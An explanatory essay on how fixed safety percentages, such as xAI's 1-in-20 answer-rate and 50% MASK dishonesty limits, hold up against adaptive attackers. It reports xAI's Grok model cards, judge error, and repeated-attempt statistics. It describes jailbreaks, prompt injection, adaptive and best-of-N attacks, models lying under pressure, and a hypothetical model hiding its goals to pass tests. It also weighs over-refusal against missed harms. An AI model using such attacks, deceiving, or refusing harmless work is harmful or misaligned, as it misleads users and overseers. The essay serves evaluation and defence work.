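# What a fixed percentage safety target means against an adaptive adversary

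## What a safety percentage measures, and what an attacker changes

A safety percentage for an AI system is a failure rate on a test. The tester sends inputs to a language model (a program that replies to text with text, like the one behind ChatGPT), counts the replies that the developer wanted to prevent, and divides by the number of inputs. For example, a developer may restrict some requests, such as those for instructions for making a weapon. If the model answers 1 in 20 restricted requests instead of refusing, its answer rate is 5%. xAI, which develops the Grok models, set 5% as its limit for release in its *Risk Management Framework* (2025). Developers also publish other failure rates, such as hallucination rates, which measure the share of answers, or of factual claims within answers, that are false or unsupported.

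These safety percentages can be read like a factory's defect rate only while nobody is choosing inputs to make the model fail.

### The vocabulary

Suppose a chatbot hosts a pub quiz and is instructed not to reveal the answers. If a player asks for the answer to question 7 and the bot declines, that is a refusal. If it also declines to say when the quiz starts, that is a false refusal, meaning that the model or its filter blocks a harmless request. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it is meant to refuse. For example, a player might get the answer by having the bot write a scene in which a quizmaster reads it aloud. If that technique worked for nearly every question, it would be a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works across most or all harmful requests in a domain.

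In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against its user's wishes. For example, an assistant comparing cafés for its user might open a page with a hidden line telling it to praise one of them, and comply. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes prompt injections, which defeat the user's intent, from jailbreaks, which defeat the model designer's.

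Many developers add a safety classifier, a separate model that reads inputs or outputs and blocks any it judges harmful. In the quiz, it would compare each outgoing message with the answer sheet and block any match. Developers look for weaknesses with a red team, people or programs that attack the system with its owner's permission. They report the results in a system card, which some companies call a model card, the document published with a model to report its capability and safety tests. For instance, xAI's *Grok 4 model card* (2025) covers how often the model responds deceptively and names expert-level biology as the capability of highest concern.

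### What the tester has to fix first

The 5% has no definite meaning until the tester decides which requests to send, which attacks to apply to them, how many tries to allow, who or what scores the replies, and whether to count attempts or goals.

Requests labeled harmful in a safety test are not always harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, reviewed 160 "harmful" requests that an earlier jailbreak evaluation had compiled as violations of AI companies' usage policies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they found that one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two clearly did not break it. Answering requests that break no policy lowers a model's score even though the model has done nothing wrong. Adding crude requests that every model refuses would inflate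 the score just as easily.

A tester can send each request bare or wrapped in a jailbreak, and AI Lab Watch complains in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a blog post on the 1-in-20 rule, that xAI does not specify which it means. Testers who do apply jailbreaks often use a static attack set, which is a list of prompts fixed before the test and not changed in response to the system tested. An adaptive attack is designed or revised in response to the particular defence it faces. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tried both kinds on two Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Fixed templates, such as encodings and stock role-play framings, succeeded in 0.17% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5. A search in which an attacker model rewrote its prompts after seeing the replies succeeded on 8.5% of goals against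 Opus 4.8 and 5.0% against Fable 5.

Those two pairs of figures count different things. A goal is what the attacker wants, such as the answer to question 7, and an attempt is one try at getting it. Suppose a tester makes ten attempts at each of 100 goals and records 50 successes. The attack success rate, the share of attack attempts or of attack goals in which the model does what the attacker wanted, is 5% by attempts. By goals it could be anywhere from 5% to 50%, depending on how many of the successes were on the same goals. Franco's comparison still holds when counted by goals, because the templates succeeded only 80 times against Opus 4.8 and so reached at most about 1% of the 7,826 goals.

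When success is counted by goal, the result depends heavily on the number of tries. The relevant measure is success within k attempts, the probability that at least one of k tries at the same goal succeeds. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and another scored 31%. The first method drew 392 responses for each goal and submitted the most promising one, while the second had a single response. The researchers also sent the 160 requests to an older model, Llama 2 7B Chat, with no jailbreak, and sampled 50 replies to each at a setting that makes replies vary widely. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The original evaluation, which used one reply per request and a slightly different judge, had reported 31%.

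The choice of judge alone can move the figure across a 5% line. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran eight automated judges over identical outputs. On the same 520 replies from the model Llama-3, the attack success rate was 1.9% according to one judge and 7.7% according to another; a human annotator put it at 5.0%. Some of the spread comes from error, as the judge with the high figure flagged many refusals, apparently because they mentioned bombs. Some also comes from disagreement about what counts as harm. When asked for fake news, one model wrote an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and noted that it was false. A judge that only looks for refusal phrases counts this as a successful attack, while a human reader may see nothing harmful in it.

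Chouldechova and colleagues write the effect of judge error as a formula. Let α be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. Then, on average,

measured rate = t × α + f × (1 − α)

When the true rate is low, the second term makes up most of the measured rate. With t at 90% and f at 4%, a model with a true rate of 1% has a measured rate of 4.9%, most of which is false alarms.

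### The average and the maximum

Suppose the tester has settled all of this well. There is still a choice between two quantities, and they can lie very far apart. Write s(a, g) for the probability that attack a achieves goal g. Sending the request unaltered counts as an attack too. A static test fixes a list L of attacks and averages:

S = mean over goals g of [ mean over attacks a in L of s(a, g) ]

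Robustness is the result under the best attack available within an attack budget, the attempts, time, money or computing power an attacker is allowed to spend. For a budget B:

W(B) = mean over goals g of [ maximum over attacks a costing at most B of s(a, g) ]

A high W(B) means low robustness. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives a formula of this form for image classifiers, where the attacker may change a picture only slightly and the budget is the size of the change.

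W(B) is at least S if the attacker can carry out every attack on the list. For any single goal, the mean over the list is at most the largest value on the list, which is at most the largest value among all attacks the attacker can carry out. Averaging over goals preserves this order. However, if the red team used privileged access that no outsider could get, its average may exceed what a real attacker achieves.

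The same published figure can go with very different values of W. If 19 of the 20 attacks on a list never work and one always does, S is 5%, but W is 100% for anyone who finds the one that works. If each of the 20 attacks instead works one time in 20, and no better attack is available in a single try, S and W are both 5%.

A universal jailbreak corresponds to a third arrangement, in which the attacker picks one technique and uses it on every goal:

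U(B) = maximum over attacks a costing at most B of [ mean over goals g of s(a, g) ]

This lies between S and W(B), because an attacker who can tailor the attack to each goal does at least as well as one who cannot.

Testers can measure average-case robustness. Carlini and colleagues note that a few hundred or a few thousand random samples usually suffice, but that no such procedure exists for the worst case. Because nobody can enumerate every possible attack, a tester can only run the strongest attacks available and report the most successful result. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) shows that any particular attacker gives a lower bound on the true risk, so these tests can only underestimate it. Uesato and colleagues retested published defences for image classifiers with a search that altered the pixels slightly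 and used the classifier's output scores as feedback. Two of the defences had kept 75% of manipulated images correctly labelled under weaker attacks. Under the new search, one fell below 10% and the other to zero. A third, built by training the classifier against attacks, began at 47% and showed no comparable drop. Testers therefore can't tell from a good score against a weak attack whether the defence was strong or the search was poor.

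### Worn parts and picked locks

Engineers have long had good reason to accept failure rates. If 5% of pump bearings of a certain type wear out within a year, an operator can stock spares accordingly, and publishing the figure will not make the bearings fail faster. But if 5% of known picking techniques can open a lock, burglars will look for one of those techniques, and whoever finds one can use it on every lock of that model.

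Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, show what goes wrong when an analyst treats an attack like a random mechanical failure. In their example, an attacker can carry out one of two plans: A, with a 30% chance of success, or B, with 60%. Without protection, a successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which would save 900,000 lives if the attacker used that plan, or partly against both, which would save 800,000 whichever plan the attacker used. The standard calculation predicts that the attacker will choose B, so the defender protects only against B. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, there is a 40% chance that it won't and the attacker will switch to A. Defending only against B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the defence saves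 576,000. The split defence does better even though the defender's probabilities were correct given the defender's information, because the attacker acted on better information.

*Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) gives a general version of this result. The best policy against chance concentrates resources where they have the highest impact, while the best policy against a strategist spreads them to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable site. By the same reasoning, a language model developer who works to lower S will fix whatever fails most often on the list, and may leave W unchanged.

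Random testing also tends to miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a fault that occurs once in a billion trials. That may be tolerable for an accidental fault, but someone searching for the fault does not choose inputs at random, so the one-in-a-billion rate does not apply to them.

The average is still useful against less persistent attackers. Many people who misuse a chatbot will paste in a jailbreak they found online and give up if it fails. For them, a static rate is a fair forecast, provided the tested attacks resemble what they paste. Even Nasr and colleagues, who harshly criticize static tests, grant that filters have practical value against unsophisticated and opportunistic attacks. The average is also useful for measuring hallucinations, which usually involve no adversary.

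### What the attacker knows

How good the best attack is depends on what its designer knows about the defence. By convention, security engineers assume the attacker knows the design. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, traces this rule to August Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who wrote in 1883 that a military telegraph cipher system must be one the enemy could steal without causing trouble. In the modern version, security must depend only on the choice of keys, and everything else is treated as public. Claude Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), also assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used". He called this "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because a system's owner must expect it to be discovered eventually.

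The convention does allow secrets. Carlini and colleagues accept a small one if the defender can easily replace it and the attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. A cryptographic key meets both conditions. The blind spots of a safety classifier seem to meet neither, because retraining takes time and the attacker learns a little more from every message that passes or gets blocked.

Testers who follow the convention strictly run white-box tests, in which the attacker has full access to the model's internal workings. In black-box tests, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) defends the white-box standard, arguing that it permits the strongest attacks and so gives the most accurate measure of a defence. A white-box result overstates what outsiders can do today to a commercial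 chatbot, because they see only its replies. This is the safer error, since a defence that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less, while a defence tested only against a less informed attacker may fail against a fully informed one. But a white-box test with unlimited computing power doesn't show what resources an outsider would need to break the defence. A developer who wants to know that has to set a limit on the attacker's resources and test at that limit.

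### Refusing and resisting

A program that replied "no" to every message would be perfectly robust, with an answer rate of zero and a W(B) of zero at any budget, but it would be useless. xAI's internal benchmark contains both harmless and restricted questions, but the 1-in-20 limit applies only to the restricted ones, so a model could meet it by declining nearly everything. Any report of an answer rate should therefore include the false refusal rate, which is the share of harmless questions the model declines.

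The harder case is a model that declines most of a test's prompts but readily complies when it does answer. Franco found something close to this. Under adaptive search, Fable 5 looked clearly more robust than Opus 4.8, with attacks succeeding on 5.0% of goals compared with 8.5%. But Fable 5 returned text only 56% of the time, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8, across this search and a second attack that used a single persuasive rewording with no feedback. Among attempts that drew a reply, the search succeeded at almost the same rate, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. This adjustment is rough because each model replied to a different subset of prompts, and a blank reply does protect against that attempt. However, Franco sent only harmful requests, so the results don't show how many harmless ones Fable 5 would also have turned away.

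Success rates differ between models even among attempts that drew a reply. On those attempts, the rewording succeeded 0.7% of the time against Fable 5, 3.1% against Opus 4.8 and 9.5% against Fable 5.1, a newer model on which Franco also ran both attacks. Franco read a sample of the successes against Fable 5.1 and found that roughly a fifth opened with a refusal, a defensive remark or an educational framing. The model typically then supplied the substance anyway, but a judge that read only the first line would have recorded a refusal.

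## The numbers developers have written down, and how they were chosen

xAI made the release of its models depend on two percentages. In the *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, xAI required an answer rate below 1 in 20 on restricted biology and chemistry queries, and a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a public benchmark of whether a model lies under pressure. By the end of June 2026 both limits had gone from its framework. In between, xAI released one model above the MASK limit and another that exceeded it in one of its two modes.

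### Where the two limits came from

In a draft framework of February 2025, xAI listed benchmarks with thresholds it had not yet chosen. It gave the threshold for MASK as "<X%", with "<50%" as an example. By August, xAI had adopted "<50%" as the limit.

The draft contained no 1-in-20 limit. For biology, it proposed ceilings on a model's abilities, again as examples. One was 15% on a test of practical virology on which expert virologists average 22.1%. The best models of the time already scored 35.4%, and Grok 4, which xAI released that summer, reached 60% on the test's text-only questions. Such a ceiling would have been hard to keep. The August framework instead limits how often a model answers restricted queries, regardless of its abilities. xAI developed the queries with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. The restricted ones presumably cover the steps that xAI bars its models from helping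 with, such as evading supply controls or working with dangerous pathogens in unapproved laboratories.

MASK has 1,000 questions, and each involves at least two conversations. In one, the model has a reason to lie. For example, it might play a zoo's marketing assistant while a tourist asks whether the zoo keeps living woolly mammoths. In another, someone asks the same thing neutrally, to establish what the model believes. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and contradicts it under pressure. The remainder includes evasions and refusals as well as honest answers, so a dishonesty rate of 49% doesn't mean the model was honest 51% of the time. Grok 2, an older model, lied on 63% of the questions and was honest on only 14%, according to AI Lab Watch's post.

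xAI (2025) repeated both limits in a *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* dated 30 December. In the version that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) dropped them. It now applies "acceptance criteria" to each risk, adds a safety margin, and reaches a final decision that also reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". The framework gives no values for the criteria or the margin. The new wording has one real advantage, which is that evaluators can take account of expert red-teaming and of how reliable a test was, neither of which entered into the 1-in-20 rule. However, an outsider would struggle to show that xAI had broken it.

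### What the 1-in-20 rule left open

xAI stated the limit in a single sentence. It did not specify whether testers apply jailbreaks, how many times they may try the same question, or whether the rate belongs to the model alone or to the model behind its filters. Nor did it explain why the figure was 1 in 20, when 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000 would have fitted the sentence equally well.

The number of tries alone could decide whether a model passes. A model that answers 8 of 200 restricted questions on the first try scores 4%, but if it answers three more on a later try, it scores 5.5%.

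Both versions also end with the qualification that, for some releases, the expected benefits might outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark. xAI gave the example of a model that helps defenders against cyberattacks more than it helps attackers. In the February draft, xAI wrote before this qualification that safeguards are adequate only if benchmark results fall within the stated thresholds. It left that sentence out of the August version.

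### How the Grok models measured up

xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. The card followed on 20 August, the same day as the framework. In it, xAI gave a MASK dishonesty rate of 43%, which met the new limit. It also reported that the model answered about 0% of a broad set of criminal requests, but it gave no separate figure for restricted biology and chemistry, so readers could not tell whether Grok 4 met the 1-in-20 limit.

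Six days later, xAI released a model for programmers with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI suggested in its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) that its safety training might be partly responsible, because it teaches the model to answer anything that shows no clear intent to do something prohibited. The company added that the result raised no serious concerns, since it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. AI Lab Watch objected that the MASK limit made no exception for coding models. The qualification about benefits might have covered the release, but xAI did not invoke it in the card.

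Grok 4 Fast can either reason in writing before it replies or skip that step. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports a dishonesty rate of 47% with reasoning and 63% without. xAI had written in the framework that it uses the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before every conversation, to tell its models not to deceive. Grok 4 Fast's deployed prompt contained no explicit instruction to that effect. When xAI tried adding one, the rates fell to 21% with reasoning and 54% without, so the mode without reasoning would still have exceeded the limit.

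That November, xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gave the first figures for restricted biology and chemistry. The input filter, a safety classifier that reads requests before the model does, missed 3% of the biology queries and, to the nearest percent, none of the chemistry queries. The model may refuse some of the queries the filter misses, so it answered at most about 3%, within the 5% limit. When xAI added attacks that it labels prompt injection, the filter missed 20% of the biology queries and 12% of the chemistry queries. To stay below 5% on biology, the model would have had to refuse more than three quarters of the queries that got past the filter. xAI did not report whether the model did.

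On MASK, Grok 4.1 scored 49% with reasoning and 46% without. With 1,000 questions, chance typically moves such a rate by about 1.6 percentage points, so 49% is not clearly below the limit. xAI also disclosed that it had mistakenly tested refusals only in English for its earlier cards. On the full set of six languages, Grok 4.1 answered 7% of harmful requests with reasoning and 5% without, compared with 0% in the earlier cards. The 1-in-20 limit did not apply to this broader set, and part of the difference may come from the change of model.

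In April 2026, while the December framework was still in force, xAI published its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). xAI wrote that its filter refuses "almost all" direct requests for restricted knowledge, but gave no percentage. The MASK rate fell to 27%, on a modified version of the benchmark.

Grok 4.5 launched on 8 July, eight days after the new framework took effect (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). xAI was by then doing business as SpaceXAI. The *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model refused 97.9% of dangerous queries in biology and 96.7% in chemistry, which leaves 2.1% and 3.3% not refused. The dishonesty rate is 0.67%, but SpaceXAI had changed the grading so that a reply no longer counts as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. SpaceXAI now treats the dishonesty result as a "release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". Grok 4.5 would thus have been below both old limits,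 which had just lapsed, though it was measured on different tests.

SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports that the model refused every dangerous biology and chemistry query. It also says the model's dangerous knowledge stays below the safety thresholds defined in SpaceXAI's framework, but the June text states no such thresholds. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* has since announced another model, which has its own card.

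| Model | Card published | MASK dishonesty (limit until June 2026: under 50%) | Restricted biology and chemistry (limit until June 2026: under 5% answered) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 43% | no separate figure |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% | no separate figure |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | 47% with reasoning, 63% without | no separate figure |
| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | 49% with reasoning, 46% without | filter missed 3% and 0%; under attack, 20% and 12% |
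| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 27% (modified test) | no figure |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 0.67% (new grading) | 2.1% and 3.3% not refused |
| Grok 4.6 | later in 2026 | 1.90% (new grading) | 0% and 0% not refused |

### Was the rule worth having?

AI Lab Watch calls both limits nearly meaningless and argues that meeting them is little evidence of safety. On misuse, it mainly objects that xAI measured a static dataset, and a low rate there is no protection once users find a universal jailbreak. It also reports that, about a week after xAI published near-zero answer rates, Grok 4 still complied with a plain request for detailed procedures for making a nerve agent. It suspects that xAI's test queries were unrealistic, perhaps because they contained open statements of harmful intent. The Grok 4 card lends this some support, since xAI describes the queries there as "demonstrating clear intent" to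 commit offences.

AI Lab Watch has a more fundamental objection to the MASK limit. xAI uses the benchmark to judge the risk of losing control of a model, but MASK measures whether a model will lie when its instructions push it to. A model with hidden goals could behave honestly during the test in order to be released. AI Lab Watch adds that 50% would be far too lax even if the benchmark measured the right thing. One commenter doubted that a modern model would believe it was a zoo's marketing assistant. SpaceXAI later changed the grading, which addresses the commenter's doubt but not the objection about hidden goals.

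One argument for the rule is that it was public and outsiders could check part of it. MASK is a public benchmark, so anyone with access to a model can run it, and AI Lab Watch used xAI's own card to point out, within days, that Grok Code Fast 1 was over the limit. Nobody could have done that with a promise to keep dishonesty "acceptable". The 1-in-20 limit was harder to check, because its benchmark is internal and most of the cards omitted the result. The rule did not stop either of the releases above the MASK limit. It only required xAI to explain itself, and the company did not do so for Grok 4 Fast.

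### Other developers, and what the law asks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI. It used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores measure what companies have committed to in writing, and a company may do more or less in practice.

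All twelve developers scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Their thresholds often use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Several developers measure risk relative to their competitors, and the researchers warn that this could lower standards across the industry.

xAI fell below 25% too, despite its two percentages. The likely reason is that Stelling and colleagues define a risk tolerance as the probability and severity of harm that a company will accept. An answer rate is what they call a key control indicator, a measurable sign of how well a safeguard works. They want developers to state both, and to show that meeting the indicator keeps the risk within the tolerance. xAI published an indicator with no tolerance behind it.

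When the wording of a commitment leaves room for judgment, it matters who interprets it. Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic documented a dedicated executive risk officer in detail, while Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 mentioned a related role. They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later revisions without a clear justification. xAI did the same after their assessment, removing its limits in 2026 without explaining the change in its new framework.

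The law does not supply the missing numbers. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU AI Office a framework that meets set criteria for risk management. xAI's 2026 framework cites the Code's safety chapter and appears to follow its approach, in which the developer sets acceptance criteria for each risk, allows a margin, and releases the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for violating it, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. The threat of fines gives companies a reason to avoid precise promises, because a measured rate of 6% would break a promise of "under 1 in 20" but may not break a promise of "appropriate"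 safeguards.

### Round figures and comparisons with the last model

The simplest way to choose a limit is to pick a round number. The 50% limit on MASK was clearly chosen this way, and the 1 in 20 limit probably was too, since xAI never derived it from anything. An arbitrary limit is still somewhat useful because it gives outsiders a fixed point for noticing backsliding, but they can't tell from a passing result how much harm to expect.

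A developer can also require only that a new model be no worse than the last one. xAI did this in the Grok 4.20 card, concluding that the model, with safeguards, did not pose "significantly more risk than prior generations of models". The comparison is easy to make and doesn't require the developer to decide how much risk is acceptable. However, a new model can pass with the same flaws as the previous one, and small allowances add up. If each release may be a tenth worse than the one before, an answer rate of 2% passes 4% after eight releases.

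A rule of "no worse than before" also requires someone to decide which results count, because a new model can do better on one test and worse on another. Grok 4.20 was less dishonest than Grok 4.1 on MASK, though on a modified version of the test. On AgentDojo, a set of prompt injection tests, its attack success rate was 33%, compared with 5% for Grok 4.1 with reasoning. (xAI does not specify whether it counts attempts or goals.) Grok 4.6 complied with 0.04% of the attacks in SpaceXAI's standard set of jailbreaks, down from 0.73% for Grok 4.5, but its compliance on StrongREJECT, another test of harmful requests, rose from 1.5% to 3.9%.

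### The price of a false refusal

A third approach starts from how many harmless requests the developer is willing to block. A safety classifier typically scores each request, and the developer sets the cut-off score above which the system blocks it. A lower cut-off catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. The developer can plot the two error rates at every cut-off and pick a point on the resulting trade-off curve where the rate of false refusals is tolerable.

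Suppose a chatbot receives a million biology and chemistry questions a month, of which 1,000 are harmful. The developer is considering three cut-offs:

| Cut-off | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1% (10) | 5% (49,950) |
| Middle | 5% (50) | 1% (9,990) |
| Loose | 15% (150) | 0.2% (1,998) |

A developer who can tolerate blocking 1% of harmless requests will choose the middle cut-off, and so will miss 1 in 20 harmful ones. That miss rate depends on how good the classifier is and how many complaints the developer will accept, not on how much damage the 50 missed requests could do.

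To take the damage into account, the developer can compare how many more harmless requests each stricter cut-off blocks with how many more harmful ones it catches. Moving from the loose cut-off to the middle one catches 100 more harmful requests and blocks 7,992 more harmless ones, or about 80 for each additional harmful request caught. Moving from the middle cut-off to the strict one catches only 40 more and blocks another 39,960, or about 1,000 for each. So the strict cut-off makes sense only if missing one harmful request is at least as bad as turning away about 1,000 harmless ones. That may well be true of requests for help with a biological weapon, but it surely isn't true of most requests that chatbots refuse.

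SpaceXAI argues that false refusals in biology hinder health workers and researchers, including those trying to detect outbreaks early, and it rates this risk as equal to that of aiding malicious users. It probably means that the two risks are equally serious overall, which doesn't settle how many false refusals are as bad as one missed harmful request. If it meant that one false refusal is as bad as one missed harmful request, the loose cut-off would be best, because it makes the fewest errors in total.

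Some developers and testers now report both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. On SpaceXAI's own cybersecurity test, Grok 4.5 complied with 7.8% of harmful or dual-use requests (those with both legitimate and harmful uses) and refused none of the harmless ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 complied with 25.0% and refused 1.1%, while Anthropic's Opus 4.8 complied with 22.8% and refused none. Part of the gap may be because other developers allow some dual-use requests on purpose. LatchBio, a biology software company, instead combines refusals of disguised harmful tasks and completions of routine research into one weighted score, on which an updated version of Grok 4.6 did better than any other model the company had tested. The weights determine how many false refusals a caught attack is worth, so two models with the same score could make different mistakes.

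The curve also moves when someone attacks the classifier, as it did for Grok 4.1's filter. A developer who chooses a cut-off using ordinary requests is therefore choosing a miss rate for people who don't try to evade the classifier.

### Working back from tolerable harm

The remaining approach is to decide how much harm is tolerable and calculate the answer rate from that:

permitted answer rate = tolerable harmful answers ÷ attempts

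Suppose a developer will accept a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that its model contributes to a catastrophe, and experts estimate that each harmful answer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to one. The developer can then tolerate about 10 harmful answers a year. If people try 200 times a year to get such answers, the permitted success rate is 10 ÷ 200, or 5%. A 5% limit can therefore be defensible, but only under these assumptions. If each harmful answer were ten times as likely to lead to a catastrophe, the permitted rate would be 0.5%.

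xAI has published only part of what this calculation needs. Its August 2025 framework focused on events that cause more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, which defines severity but not how probable such an event may be. In the 2026 framework it undertakes to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm, but gives no estimates.

The number of attempts is the hardest part to estimate, because it depends on how well the safeguards hold. If someone found a weakness and posted it online, attempts could rise from 200 a year to 20,000. The permitted rate would then fall to 10 ÷ 20,000, or 0.05%. If the model still answered 5% of attempts, it would give 1,000 harmful answers, and the chance of a catastrophe would be nearly 10% instead of 0.1%.

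In practice the answer rate would also rise, because the newcomers would copy the technique that works. If the technique succeeds four times in five, 20,000 attempts produce 16,000 harmful answers. A developer who divides by the number of attempts seen before the weakness became known will therefore set the limit far too high.

The permitted success rate also depends on how quickly the developer responds. At 500 new attempts a day, it takes 40 days to reach 20,000. A developer who closes the gap within two days faces only 1,000, which raises the permitted rate from 0.05% to 1%. That is still far below the technique's success rate of four in five, so a quick fix reduces the damage but doesn't bring it within the tolerance. AI Lab Watch criticised xAI for apparently having no plan to detect and respond to misuse, and any limit xAI derived in this way would have to include one.

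## What probability theory says about a fixed failure rate

A developer that sets a limit on a model's failure rate has to judge from a finite test whether the model meets it. If requests arrive at random, a statistician can calculate exactly how strong a claim a test of a given size supports. There are also formulas for the chance that someone succeeds after repeated attempts, but they rest on assumptions that an attacker can break.

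### What a clean test supports

A model that refuses all n restricted requests in a test may still have a true answer rate above zero. If that rate is p and the requests are independent, the chance of n refusals in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%. This bound is close to 3/n for all but the smallest tests, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember this rule when they read about an operation with no recorded complications.

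Supporting a claim of "under 5%" takes 59 results with no failures, "under 1%" takes 299, and "under 0.1%" takes about 3,000. Any failure raises the upper bound on the rate. A model that answers 8 of 200 restricted questions has a measured rate of 4%, but the upper bound is about 7%. A 200-question test supports "under 5%" only if the model answers at most 4.

The bootstrap, a common way of calculating uncertainty, hides the uncertainty that remains when a test finds no successful attacks. It draws new samples at random from the results already collected, so none of those samples will contain a successful attack either. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of repeated jailbreak attempts, gives an example in which the bootstrap interval runs from 0% to 0%, while the exact 95% upper bound is 3.6%.

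The bound holds only for requests drawn the same way as the test requests. If all 3,000 requests were plainly worded and in English, the result supports "under 0.1%" only for plainly worded requests in English. When xAI tested refusals only in English, its 0% result could not support any claim about the languages it added later. The tests must also be independent. If a tester writes 60 requests and rewords each one 50 times, and the model treats all versions of a request alike, the 3,000 results provide only as much evidence as 60.

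### Trying the same goal again

Now let an attacker try one goal k times. If each try succeeds with probability p regardless of what happened before, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

At a 5% failure rate, an attacker has a 54% chance of succeeding within 15 tries and a 99% chance within 100. Cutting the rate to 0.1% raises the number of tries needed for an even chance of success to 693, which is still not many for a program.

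Figures for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, provide a check on the formula. Gray Swan, a security company, attacked the model with prompt injections and counted successes after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, transcribed the results from Anthropic's chart as 4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0%. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% at 10 attempts and 99% at 100. It is a little too high at 10 and far too high at 100. The four other models in the chart also gave way more slowly than the formula predicts. (Newer models start lower: on a different benchmark, Opus 5 gave way 0.2% of the time on one attempt and 2.0% within 15, according to Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*.)

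### Goals of unequal difficulty

The gap probably exists because 4.7% is an average over goals, and some goals are much harder than others. Suppose an attacker has 100 goals with an average success rate of 5%. If every goal has a 5% chance on each try, the attacker achieves nearly all of them within 100 tries. If the attack always succeeds on 5 goals and never on the other 95, the success rate is 5% after one try and still 5% after a thousand. Between these extremes, the attacker achieves the easy goals early and spends the remaining tries on the hard ones. As long as each goal's chance stays the same from try to try, applying the formula to the average rate therefore gives an upper limit on the success rate after repeated tries.

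Predicting the curve requires knowing how difficulty varies across goals. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models this variation with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions over values between 0 and 1. Its two parameters, α and β, give an average of α/(α + β). When α is below 1, many goals have a success chance close to zero.

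A goal with success chance θ survives k tries with probability (1 − θ)^k. Averaging this over the Beta distribution has the effect of replacing β with β + k, and the result is exact:

surviving share = Γ(α + β) Γ(β + k) / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + k)]

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large k, the surviving share is close to a constant times k^(−α), a power law that falls much more slowly than (1 − p)^k.

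If α = 0.5 and β = 10, for example, the success rate is about 5% on one try, 30% within 10 and 70% within 100. The real figures for Opus 4.5 roughly follow this pattern, although they rose faster at first and more slowly later. With α at 0.5, halving the number of surviving goals takes about four times as many tries. Breaking 99% of the goals takes nearly 100,000 tries per goal, compared with 90 if every goal had a 5% chance of being broken on each try.

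*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that unequal difficulty causes the power law. It shows that repeated sampling on any single request should produce an exponential curve. Across 159 harmful requests, most of the models had enough requests with success rates near zero to produce a power law overall. Llama 3 8B lacked this cluster of very hard requests, and its overall curve did not follow a power law.

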